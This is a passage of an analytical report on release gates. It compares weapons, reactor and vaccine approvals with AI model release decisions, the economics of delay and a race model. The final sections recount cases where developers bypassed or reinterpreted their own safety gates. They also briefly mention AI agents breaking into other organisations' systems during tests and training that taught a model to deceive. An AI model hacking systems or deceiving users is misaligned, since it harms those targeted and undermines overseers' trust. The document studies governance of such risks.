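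One reason is that several programmes have postponed interim reviews and tests without changing their delivery dates. If a flight test slips by a year and the delivery date does not move, the programme has a year less for the remaining work, much of which is testing and repair. The people making the full-rate decision will then have either less evidence or a late programme.

GAO has repeatedly found that programmes start development before their technology is ready. Much of its evidence concerns the "middle tier", a faster route that Congress created for prototypes and systems the department hopes to finish within five years. Congress excluded programmes on this route from the definition of a major defense acquisition programme, so the milestone rules described above don't apply to them, however large. Of 40 programmes that entered between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technologies when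 they entered. The department plans to invest at least $49 billion in 23 of the most expensive programmes now on the route.

Programmes that started faster have often not finished faster. GAO found that seven of eight current programmes still had immature technologies that would need more development. A year earlier, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Report*, it had found that none of seven programmes that had left the route was ready for production or fielding. These findings show that bypassing Milestone B didn't remove the work that Milestone B is supposed to check. Immature technology may not have caused all the delay, however, because ambitious weapons start with less proven parts and also take longer for other reasons.

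The agency had already found in its 18th annual assessment, reprinted in HSToday's *GAO*, that many programmes were making decisions without first completing certain planning and testing steps. It also warned that leaders might lack complete information about programmes on the faster route.

GAO recommends that a programme start with mature technologies and develop the others separately until they work. For example, a new aircraft might first fly with an existing radar and get a better one later. The department would then have something to field while it waited, and a bad result on the new radar wouldn't threaten the whole aircraft programme. The department agreed with this recommendation, though it has also agreed with many earlier ones that it has yet to carry out in full.

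The budget process also weakens the gates. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the Pentagon makes programmes secure long-term funding before the military knows what it needs. To get that money, a programme manager has to promise a price and date early. Admitting at Milestone B that the technology isn't ready would put the funding at risk, so the manager has a reason to be optimistic instead.

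### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon is reforming its acquisition process to make it faster. In April 2025, President Trump ordered an overhaul of defence acquisition, and in November the department issued an Acquisition Transformation Strategy. The strategy would replace the formal comparison of alternatives required early in a programme, tailor tests to each programme's size and type, and manage related weapons together as portfolios.

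Part of the strategy could strengthen the gates. According to GAO, it would use plans for maturing technology to oversee middle-tier programmes, which have often lacked such plans. It would also encourage experiments with systems as close as possible to the real one. But the strategy also suggests that technology reviews during rapid prototyping could focus solely on how the parts fit together. Such a review might pass a radar that connects properly to the aircraft but can't find its target.

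Congress changed the cost gate slightly in December 2025. The Secretary no longer has to consult the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a group of senior officers, when reviewing a programme after a critical breach, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Breach of critical cost growth threshold*. An alternative to the programme now has to offer only "acceptable capability" instead of meeting the joint military requirement. The second change could make cancellation easier, since a cheaper weapon that falls short of the original specification might now count as an alternative.

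In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office's staff cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. The office kept its legal powers. The department said that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save about $300 million a year.

*Title 10, Armed Forces*, in an unofficial 2026 copy of the U.S. Code, still contains the operational-test gate, so the smaller office has to approve plans, analyse results and write reports on the same legal terms as before. If it can't keep up, programmes will wait longer or the reports will rest on less analysis. The law requires the office to write the report but doesn't set its staffing, so the department could weaken the gate without amending the law.

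### Nuclear plants: building before the final safety finding

The American nuclear regulator once approved a reactor's construction before making the final decision on its safety. A company needed a permit to build and, years later, a licence to operate. The regulator could grant the permit if it had reasonable assurance that the company could solve the remaining safety problems.

The Supreme Court examined this arrangement in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, had given the company a permit in 1956 to build an experimental breeder reactor in Michigan, even though its safety advisers thought there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run safely at that site. Labour unions sued, arguing that the law required a definite safety finding before construction.

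The Court upheld the permit by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, accepted that reactor technology was changing and that the regulator would know more by the time the plant was finished. The company would still need a full safety finding to get an operating licence, and it would lose the money it had spent on construction if the finding went against it.

Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, believed the later decision would be less free than the earlier one. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He added that no agency would want to be responsible for a "white elephant". Even if a company accepts the loss of its own money, officials will still be embarrassed to have approved the construction of a plant that never runs.

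The reactor, Fermi 1, received its operating licence. In October 1966, loose metal blocked the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown, but nobody was hurt. The accident doesn't prove Douglas right about momentum, because a regulator with nothing at stake might have missed the same fault.

A better test came in January 1984, when a licensing board refused to authorise operation of the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the quality of the construction work. This showed that a late refusal was possible, though the board approved the plant that October after further inspections and hearings. These events fit both the view that the refusal forced the company to prove its work was sound, as a supporter of two-step licensing would say, and the view that nobody was ever going to leave Byron idle, as Douglas might have said.

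The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing in 1975, introduced a combined licence in 1989, and Congress confirmed the approach in 1992. The Commission settles the main safety questions before construction and issues a single licence to build and operate the plant. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass, with the criterion for each. The operator can't load fuel until the Commission has found that the plant meets every criterion.

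Under this process, companies still spend heavily before the last decision. Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia got its combined licence in February 2012, and the Commission made its final finding in August 2022, after a decade of expensive construction. But officials had fixed the criteria before the company spent most of the money, so nobody had to decide in 2022 what level of safety to require.

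The system has drawbacks. Opponents get a narrower hearing at the end, because they have to show that the plant fails a listed criterion. If engineers learn something new about reactor safety during construction, the old list may not cover it, and the regulator has to impose new requirements separately. Early criteria work best when the design is mature, and the breeder reactor's design was not mature in 1956.

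### Operation Warp Speed: making doses before approval

Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme launched in May 2020, used concurrency on purpose. It paid companies to prepare factories and manufacture doses while the clinical trials were still running. Companies normally wait for good trial results, because a failed vaccine would leave them with worthless stock. The government took on much of that risk and backed several vaccines in case some failed.

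The decision on use stayed with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In June 2020, it said it expected a vaccine to prevent disease, or reduce its severity, in at least half of the people who received it. In October, it added that half of the trial participants should have had at least two months of follow-up after their last dose. This condition made authorisation before the November election very unlikely, and White House officials had resisted it. The FDA published it anyway, and authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

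AstraZeneca's vaccine is the best test of whether FDA authorisation was a real gate. The United States had agreed to pay up to $1.2 billion for 300 million doses, manufacturers had produced millions of them, and many other countries were already using the vaccine. The FDA still never authorised it, which left the government with a product it had paid for but couldn't use at home. In April 2021 the White House said it would give up to 60 million doses to other countries as they became available.

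This gate was easier to enforce than the F-35's. Stored vaccine doses have no effect on anyone, no clinic depends on them before approval, and nobody has to refit them when a trial finds a problem. The government had also planned for losses, so an unused vaccine was an expected cost rather than a scandal, and there were other vaccines to use instead.

The separate approval kept people from receiving untested doses, but the trials could still miss rare harms, so monitoring had to continue after vaccinations began. In April 2021, the government paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after finding six cases of a rare clotting disorder among about 6.8 million people vaccinated. A trial with some 40,000 participants, only half of whom received the vaccine, could easily have missed a harm that rare.

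### Why some gates held

The cases differ most in what a refusal would have meant on the day of the decision.

| Case | What already existed | Consequence of a refusal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35, 2024 | More than 990 aircraft, many in service | Low-rate production continues | Approved |
| Sentinel, 2024 | A design in development and an ageing missile to replace | No accepted substitute | Continued, with Milestone B rescinded |
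| Reconnaissance helicopter, 2008 | A few prototypes | Old helicopters keep flying | Ended |
| Byron, 1984 | A nearly finished reactor | The plant stands idle | Refused, then approved after more checks |
| AstraZeneca vaccine in the US | Millions of unused doses | Other vaccines take its place | Never authorised |

Having an alternative seems to have mattered more to the outcomes than how much had been spent. The government paid for large quantities of vaccine that it never used at home, while Sentinel survived before any missile was in a silo. Warp Speed paid for several vaccines from the start so that it would have alternatives, and the Army happened to have its old helicopters. The Pentagon had no comparable fallback for Sentinel. A buyer who wants a credible gate would have to pay for a fallback before reaching it, and that fallback would often have no use beyond making the gate credible.

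**Keeping the product out of use** also helped. Companies could make vaccine doses early because the FDA controlled their use, the step that could hurt someone. The F-35's main gate controlled the rate of production, while squadrons were already flying the aircraft. If the law had required the operational-test report before the first combat squadron, the Marine Corps would have had a strong reason to press for the tests years earlier. But it might also have gone without aircraft it considered good enough, which is presumably why the law allows early use.

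A gate's standard has to be set before the pressure to pass it begins. The FDA published its minimum effectiveness for a vaccine more than four months before it had one to judge, and the combined reactor licence fixes its criteria before most of the construction. Milestone B used to require certification that the technology works, but now requires only confirmation that someone considered whether it does. Under the Nunn–McCurdy rules, nobody could dispute that Sentinel had crossed the 25% limit on cost growth, but the five grounds for continuing the programme are judgements, made by the head of the department that wants the missile.

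An independent reviewer needs to have no stake in the result and to be protected from superiors who could weaken it. The FDA didn't buy the vaccines and would not have been embarrassed if one failed. Douglas worried about the white elephant because he thought a regulator who had approved the first step would have an interest in approving the second. The Pentagon's test director avoids that conflict because the office doesn't choose which weapons to develop, but the Secretary of Defense can still halve its staff.

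Finally, when one route has a strict gate, programmes take another. The middle tier exists partly because the milestones were slow. That was a fair complaint, since the threat may change in the 12 years it takes to deliver a weapon. But 18 of 40 programmes then took the faster route with technology that wasn't ready. Under GAO's proposal, programmes would have to show that their technology works, or develop it separately, before entering either route. They could still choose the faster route for its lighter paperwork, but not to avoid this requirement.

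## What does it cost to stop a model that is already trained?

The main cost of stopping a finished model is the income it would have earned. The training money is already spent, and it is less than people tend to assume. In 2024, only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing went to the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the pressure to launch comes from weekly revenue, rivals, and chips the developer ordered before it knew what the model could do.

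### A release decision in round numbers

Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, cost $1 billion to train. Just before launch, evaluators find that Heron will help with a serious cyberattack if a user phrases the request in a certain way. The safety team needs eight weeks to fix this, and an older model stays on sale in the meantime. These figures are also invented.

| Cost of waiting eight weeks | How it arises | Amount |
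|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | Heron would have earned $60 million a week more profit than the older model | $480 million |
| Lost lead | Some customers sign with a rival and never come back | $200 million |
| Idle hardware | Chips set aside for Heron do less valuable work, at a loss of $10 million a week | $80 million |
| Falling value | Rivals' new models push prices down, so the customers who do sign up pay less | $140 million |
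| Total | | $900 million |

These losses are easy to count twice, so the revenue line covers only the eight weeks, the lead line covers later profit lost from customers who have left for good, and the last line covers the lower prices that the remaining customers agree to.

The company has to weigh the $900 million cost of waiting against the harm that the fix would prevent. If launching now carries a 5% chance of an attack that does $30 billion of damage, the expected harm is 0.05 × $30 billion = $1.5 billion. This is more than the cost of waiting, so the company should wait.

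The calculation excludes the $1 billion spent on training, because that money is gone whether the company launches today, waits eight weeks or deletes Heron. A manager who adds it to the cost of waiting gets $1.9 billion and launches. If training had cost only $100 million, the same manager would have gotten $1 billion and waited, even though the danger and the market were the same.

A company can also launch too early without making this mistake. If it expects to pay for only a third of the damage, it compares the $500 million it would pay with $900 million of lost profit. Launching is then the right choice for its shareholders, and better accounting would not change that.

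Training cost does matter before the run begins, because the company can still choose not to spend the money. Suppose Heron would bring in $3 billion over its life, before subtracting the $1 billion cost of training, and there is a one-in-five chance that a gate will block it for good. The expected gain from training it is then 0.8 × $3 billion − $1 billion = $1.4 billion, instead of $2 billion without the gate. A developer that takes the gate seriously therefore has a reason to look for the danger in small models first, though that reason disappears once the run is over.

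The original training cost is also the best guide to the cost of a replacement. If the only way to fix Heron is to repeat half the run, the company would have to spend about $500 million more, and that new cost does count in the decision. A developer that borrowed heavily to train a model might also run out of cash during an eight-week delay. Anthropic is not in that danger. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's stock-market prospectus. Smaller developers may be more at risk.

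### How much a training run costs

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. Epoch AI multiplied about 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip by a rental price of roughly $2 an hour. The main weakness of the estimate is the number of hours, which rests largely on vague public statements by xAI.

Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives about $1.2 billion. The actual cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the wide range shows how little outsiders know about a single run.

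An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of the largest final training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost would pass $1 billion by 2027, and a run one year after Grok 4 would cost about $1.2 billion. Not every new model follows the trend. For example, OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI passed up a longer run because of strong market pressure.

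These sums cover only the last step of a longer process. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on computing for research and development (R&D). They took the spending of the Chinese companies among them from stock-market documents.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share for final runs |
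|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. These shares are rough, partly because about 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs comes from one video model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The figures also measure money rather than computation, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

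Most of the other spending keeps its value if a gate blocks the model. An experiment that showed how to get more out of the training data is just as useful for Osprey, Heron's successor. Some of the research does lose its value if the model is blocked because of a flaw in the training method, for example if the company finds that its way of rewarding the model taught it to deceive. But the company would want to know that before using the method again.

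Revenue is much larger. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise that by 10%, each week of delay would cost about $130 million in sales, and four weeks would cost more than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole Grok 4 training run. The 10% is an assumption, and sales are not profit. But thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth that quarter partly to a period when its models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others, which suggests that a developer can lose substantial sales by falling behind.

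A lead also shrinks over time. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training computation. Followers can skip many of the leader's failed experiments and train on the leader's outputs. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for such training. Rivals can't train on the outputs of a model they have no access to, so holding Heron back would protect part of its lead but give up the sales.

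### Weights compared with aircraft

Stopping a fighter program at an early production gate saves most of its acquisition cost. Suppose an air force spends $20 billion developing a fighter and plans to buy 500 of them at $160 million each. If it refuses to start production, it keeps $80 billion, or four-fifths of the total. Pentagon estimates have put the purchase of the aircraft at roughly the same share of the F-35's acquisition cost.

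By the time Heron reaches its release gate, the developer has already paid for the experiments, the researchers and the training run. Another copy of the weights costs almost nothing, because a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

A release gate comes before a great deal of spending, because running copies of a trained model for millions of people is expensive. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of its computing bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The share was higher at OpenAI, which used roughly half of its 2025 computing for research and half for serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

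But a developer that refuses to release a model loses income, whereas an air force that refuses to buy a fighter keeps money it can spend on something else. Anthropic's customers paid it $16.3 billion in those six months, almost seven times what it cost to serve them. This lost income seems a bigger difference between the two gates than the money already spent, and it is a reason to doubt that a developer's own managers will enforce a release gate as firmly as a buyer might.

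Hardware is also easier to contain. If the air force stops production after 50 fighters, only those 50 exist, and a thief would have to take one of them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that outsiders or its own employees could get hold of proprietary information about its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If someone copies Heron's weights, they will still have the copy after the launch is cancelled. A thief with few chips could run only a few copies of the model, but those might be enough for a serious cyberattack, and a government that stole the weights could run more in its own data centres.

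On the other hand, a developer that drops a model can reuse the chips that trained it. Heron's developer could use its chips for another model the next day. An aircraft plant is full of tools that fit only one aircraft, and its suppliers have trained staff to make parts that nobody else wants.

The developer may not have to scrap the whole model. If $800 million of Heron's cost went on pretraining and $200 million on reinforcement learning, and the dangerous behaviour came from the reinforcement learning, the team can go back to the pretrained base and train it differently, losing the $200 million and the time spent on that stage. If the danger comes from knowledge the model picked up in pretraining, much less of the model is worth keeping.

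Hardware costs support this argument. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Grok 4's final run cost an estimated 1.3% of the price of one such centre. A developer that abandons a model can therefore keep nearly everything it has paid for, so the money already spent is a weak argument for releasing a dangerous model. These figures don't weaken the commercial reasons for launching, which are much stronger.

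### Chips that are already on order

The hardware creates a different problem because it arrives on a schedule unrelated to the tests. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that Anthropic must book much of its computing capacity years ahead, before it knows how much customers will use. The prospectus links recent revenue to capacity that Anthropic bought 12 to 18 months earlier.

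Suppose the company ordered a new cluster in early 2026 for delivery in July 2027, and planned to train Osprey on it. In July, Heron's evaluators say they need two more months. A one-gigawatt centre with a five-year life costs about $8.5 billion a year, or roughly $160 million a week, counting running costs and a fifth of the purchase price. If Osprey's training waited for the evaluators to finish, about $1.4 billion worth of capacity would go unused. Anyone who wants Osprey to wait has to justify that loss, while the harm from starting too soon is uncertain.

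Most of that $1.4 billion is also a sunk cost, because the company owes it whether the chips run or not. The real loss is whatever the chips could have done in those two months. That loss could be small at Anthropic, which treats its computing as a single resource that it can shift between training, research and customers, and says customers want more than it can supply. It could use Osprey's chips to serve its older models until the evaluators finish. SpaceX already rents out some of its capacity to outside companies, including Anthropic and Google.

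This works only while demand exceeds supply. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, more than twice the company's revenue at its second-quarter pace. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that Reuters put the planned spending at no less than $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which the company either can't cancel or must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. That share comes to more than $400 billion. Other tallies run as high as $807 billion because they include deals that depend on delivery or other conditions.

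A company needs growing revenue to pay such bills, and it may doubt that today's models can bring in enough. Each large order therefore makes the next model more necessary, even if the company signed the order before anyone had tested the previous model. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. The company also acknowledges that new models may arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly.

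Contract terms can reduce the pressure. After an initial period, Anthropic can leave its deal with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice. Its contracts with Google and Amazon set minimum payments and let it leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the terms. A developer that wants room to pause could ask for more contracts like the SpaceXAI one, or for the right to postpone delivery. It would probably pay more, since short-term computing usually costs more per unit.

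### Experiments on money already spent

The people who approved the project may not want to stop it, even if the calculations favour stopping. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Barry Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play an executive allocating research money between two divisions of a company. Half chose which division would get $10 million, and the other half learned that an earlier executive had chosen. Each student then read either that the chosen division had since done well or that it had done badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

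Students who had personally backed a failing division gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division roughly $8 million to $9.5 million. So neither failure alone nor responsibility for a success had much effect on the amount.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked a question similar to a release decision. A company has spent $10 million on a plane that radar can't detect, and the project is 90% complete when a rival starts selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 people, 41 (85%) would have spent the last tenth of the research money to finish the plane. Another group read that an employee had suggested spending the company's last $1 million of research money on such a plane, with the rival's plane already on the market. Of these 60 people, 10 (17%) agreed.

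In one experiment, a university theatre charged sixty season-ticket buyers $15, $13 or $8 at random. In the first half of the season, those who paid the full $15 went to 4.1 of the five plays on average, and the others went to about 3.3. There was no reliable difference in the second half. If the effect of money already spent fades in the same way in companies, it will be strongest at a release gate, which usually comes soon after the company has paid for training.

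The radar example mixes up spending and progress, because a project that has used 90% of its budget is also nearly finished. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland (1993) varied the two separately and found that people responded to how close the project was to completion, not to how much had been spent. For Heron, being nearly finished can be a good reason to continue if the model is safe, since the last week of work may bring in all its revenue. It is not a good reason if nobody should use the finished model.

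Later results are mixed. In 2014 the Many Labs project, led by Richard Klein and colleagues, asked more than 6,000 people in 36 samples whether they would go to a football match on a freezing day. Those who imagined having paid for the ticket were more inclined to go than those who imagined getting it free, by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. A 2012 meta-analysis of 166 samples by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that people escalate their commitment more when they have already spent more and when they made the original decision themselves.

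But J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues (1993) found little sign of escalation in decisions about advertising and product design. In a field experiment in Zambia, Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro (2010) found no evidence that households used a water purifier more because they had paid more for it. The sunk-cost effect seems real but modest, and most of the evidence comes from people with no money at stake. A billion-dollar launch is not evidence of the effect if ordinary profit would explain it as well.

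The finding about responsibility is more useful for designing a gate. The executive who approved Heron's training run should not also decide whether to release the model. Justice Douglas distrusted regulators who had already approved a reactor's construction for much the same reason.

Robert Cooper, who developed the Stage-Gate method that many manufacturers use for new products, described a similar problem in a 2008 review of the method. He complained that at many companies' gates, projects slow down for the review meeting but managers rarely end them. He cited benchmarking research in which only about a third of businesses had rigorous gates throughout the process. Cooper advises companies on running gates, so he has some interest in finding them badly run. A low cancellation rate can also mean that a company chose its projects well. It is more worrying when projects pass without the evidence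 the gate requires.

### The release race as a game

Companies may release too early even if everyone in them ignores sunk costs. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint marked "preliminary and incomplete", models this as a race between two firms. Each firm chooses when to release its model. The model's quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the harm it does to society falls as quality rises. The firm that releases first gets more than half of the market.

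A firm that releases at time t earns

e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s

where r is the rate at which it discounts later income, v is what customers will pay for that quality, and s is its market share. The cost of training isn't in the formula, so the results don't depend on anyone being reluctant to write off past spending.

A firm with no rival would wait until further improvement was no longer worth the delay, at a time Qi calls t_M. With a rival, each firm compares leading with following. The follower has nobody left to beat, so it can wait until t_M, but it gets only the smaller share. The race ends at the earliest time t* when leading pays as well as following:

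e^(−rt*) × v(q(t*)) × α = e^(−rt_M) × v(q(t_M)) × (1 − α)

In Qi's example, the first firm gets 70% of the market, r is 0.1, quality is 1 − e^(−t), and customers pay in proportion to quality. The units of time are arbitrary. A firm with no rival would release at 2.40, when quality is 91% of the maximum. A follower that waits until then earns 0.215. A leader earns the same amount by releasing as early as 0.38, when quality is only 32% of the maximum. After that moment, each firm would rather lead than follow and knows that the other would too, so both release at 0.38. The best release time for society is 2.64.

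The table gives Qi's results for four policies, with the quality at release calculated from the same formula. Welfare is the value to customers minus the harm, so a negative number means society would be better off without the models.

| Policy | Release time | Quality at release | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 32% | −0.587 |
| Compulsory delay of about 0.19 | 0.38 | 17% | −1.144 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 54% | 0.109 |
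| Voluntary commitment that firms can't break | 2.40 | 91% | 0.702 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 93% | 0.705 |

The standard does best because neither firm can release before its model is good enough, which removes the reward for releasing early. The tax makes firms care about harm but leaves them racing for the larger share, and it closes only 54% of the welfare gap. A voluntary commitment works almost as well as a standard if it is credible. If a firm can drop it when a rival gets close, both firms go back to releasing at 0.38. Qi also concedes that a standard regulators can't define precisely may be no more than a delay.

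The claim about delays is the most surprising, and it doesn't seem to follow from the equations. Qi assumes that a firm must announce that its model is ready, stop improving it, and then wait before releasing it. The paper concludes that firms will announce earlier to make up for the wait, and so release worse models at the same time as before. But the wait reduces the leader's and the follower's earnings by the same factor, so the factor cancels out when the two are compared. The firms would announce at 0.38, when they would otherwise have released, and release the same model 0.19 later. Welfare would be about −0.58, almost the same as with no policy.

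In Qi's account, delays backfire only if firms have to stop improving their models while they wait. If they can keep working, a delay leads to better models. We can therefore learn little from this result about Anthropic's 14-day wait, which doesn't require the company to stop working on the new model.

The model also predicts that firms release earlier when they have more competitors. With five firms instead of two, the formula gives a release time of 0.08 and a quality of 8%. No real company would sell an AI model that unfinished, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. Qi counts four launches in November 2025 as confirmation of the theory, but the companies might also have launched together because they all got new chips at about the same time.

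A bigger problem is the assumption that a better model does less harm. This is reasonable when more work would fix errors or improve safeguards. But if another two months of training would teach Heron to break into a bank, the better model would do more harm, and a firm that rushes its release might put out a less dangerous model than one that keeps training. A minimum standard for quality would then have to measure safeguards separately from abilities. Otherwise, it could hold back the weaker model and pass the one that can break into a bank.

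## When have AI developers' gates held, and when were they bypassed?

Most known cases of a developer holding back a model date from the second half of 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The best-known bypasses took place between 2022 and early 2026, before any such incident and when a launch was close. The developer either went ahead without the required evidence or interpreted its own rule so that it no longer applied.

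The public usually learns of a bypass from former employees, journalists or watchdog groups, and of a pause from the company itself. If managers quietly dropped a model after a bad test, or let one through, nobody outside the company would know. So we can't infer from the known cases how often gates hold, but we can learn something about the conditions in which they do.

### GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing search users in India, months before OpenAI released the model. The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board had to review such models before users got them, but it had not approved this test.

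Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in June 2024 and said the board did nothing to stop a wider launch once it found out. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed Kokotajlo's account. OpenAI replied in general terms that it was proud of its safety record. OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting, according to a 2025 Wall Street Journal article taken from Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*.

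This is the clearest bypass on record, because the company that ran the test has admitted it. The board was responsible for the decision, but Microsoft could deploy the model without its approval. Neither company seems to have lost business as a result.

### GPT-4o and the launch party

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, five months after introducing its first *Preparedness Framework* and the day before Google's annual developer conference. The framework allowed a release only if the model's risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower.

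That July, OpenAI employees told The Washington Post that leaders had set the launch date before the tests were done and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. The safety team squeezed its tests into about a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. A member of the team responsible for the tests said the testing had met the framework's requirements, but that the company was rethinking how it did it.

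The Wall Street Journal reported that a new analysis after the launch had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. The safety report that OpenAI published in August rated persuasion as medium, which was within the limit for release.

GPT-4o formally passed. Critics say it could hardly have failed, because testers would have had to get a bad result within days, and one clear enough to make managers cancel a public event. The evidence comes mostly from anonymous staff, but OpenAI confirmed in its response that the schedule was tight.

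### Models that came out before their safety reports

In 2025, three large developers released models without publishing safety reports alongside them. The gate in these cases was only a promise to publish. For example, Google and OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 to report on significant new models.

| Model | Release in 2025 | Safety report | The developer's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | The first release was "experimental", and Google had tested the model |
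| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No separate report | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its report in April. The late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, because Google may have known everything in it before the release. But nobody outside Google could check that for the first three weeks of public use.

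Two of the three answers depend on what the developer calls the release. If an "experimental" launch doesn't count as a release, or a model doesn't count as frontier, no report is due. Sometimes the distinction is fair, since a small update to an old model hardly needs a hundred-page report. But the developer applies the label, and it does so when a report would be inconvenient. The main consequence of being late was bad publicity. In August 2025, for instance, sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its international safety commitments.

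OpenAI has since done better on timing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) carries the date 17 November, the day the company launched the model.

### Claude Opus 4 and the missing definition

Anthropic used to grade its protections by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. In its first policy, of September 2023, it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It wanted to settle the rules for each level before building a model that might need them.

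In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because its tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not kept a promise it made in 2023. Anthropic's policy, updated eight days before the launch, described in broad terms the abilities that would call for ASL-4, but it lacked the detailed warning tests that the company had also promised.

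Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It also noted that it had published past versions of the policy. Obsolete found that the main version history did not mention the dropped promise, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

This is one of the best-documented cases, with documents supporting both sides. Anthropic broke no rule that still applied in May 2025, but it had replaced the relevant rule seven months earlier, when it could probably see that a model of this kind was coming. The company did implement the ASL-3 protections, which makes this a milder case than India. It also ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, but the lack of the promised warning tests made that conclusion harder for outsiders to judge.

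### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High for cyberattack capability as a precaution. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped some of the safeguards its framework required at that level, which were meant to protect against the model deceiving its users or working against their aims. The group also alleged that OpenAI had broken California law.

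Fortune reported that OpenAI responded that it had followed its framework, though it called the wording ambiguous. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It had no definitive way to measure that autonomy, but believed from indirect tests that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it.

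Critics said that the wording was not ambiguous and that, even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the launch. The second point is hard to rebut, because a company that discovers an unclear rule when a model is ready will naturally prefer the reading that allows its release, and may sincerely believe it. OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to do harm unprompted. But the company relied on a missing measurement to conclude that a safeguard wasn't required. Under a default like the one described earlier for safety cases, missing evidence would have kept the safeguard in place.

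### Two early delays at Anthropic

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Anthropic had an early version of its first model, Claude 1, and chose not to release it. Dario Amodei has since said the company wanted to avoid starting an arms race. In remarks quoted by NDTV, he said the world "probably" gained a few months, and that the wait was very expensive for Anthropic and probably lost it the lead in consumer AI.

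No written gate required this, because Anthropic did not have a safety policy until almost a year later. The person who made the decision gave this account long afterwards. Still, Anthropic gave up a large market for a delay of at most a few months, because its restraint ended as soon as a rival acted.

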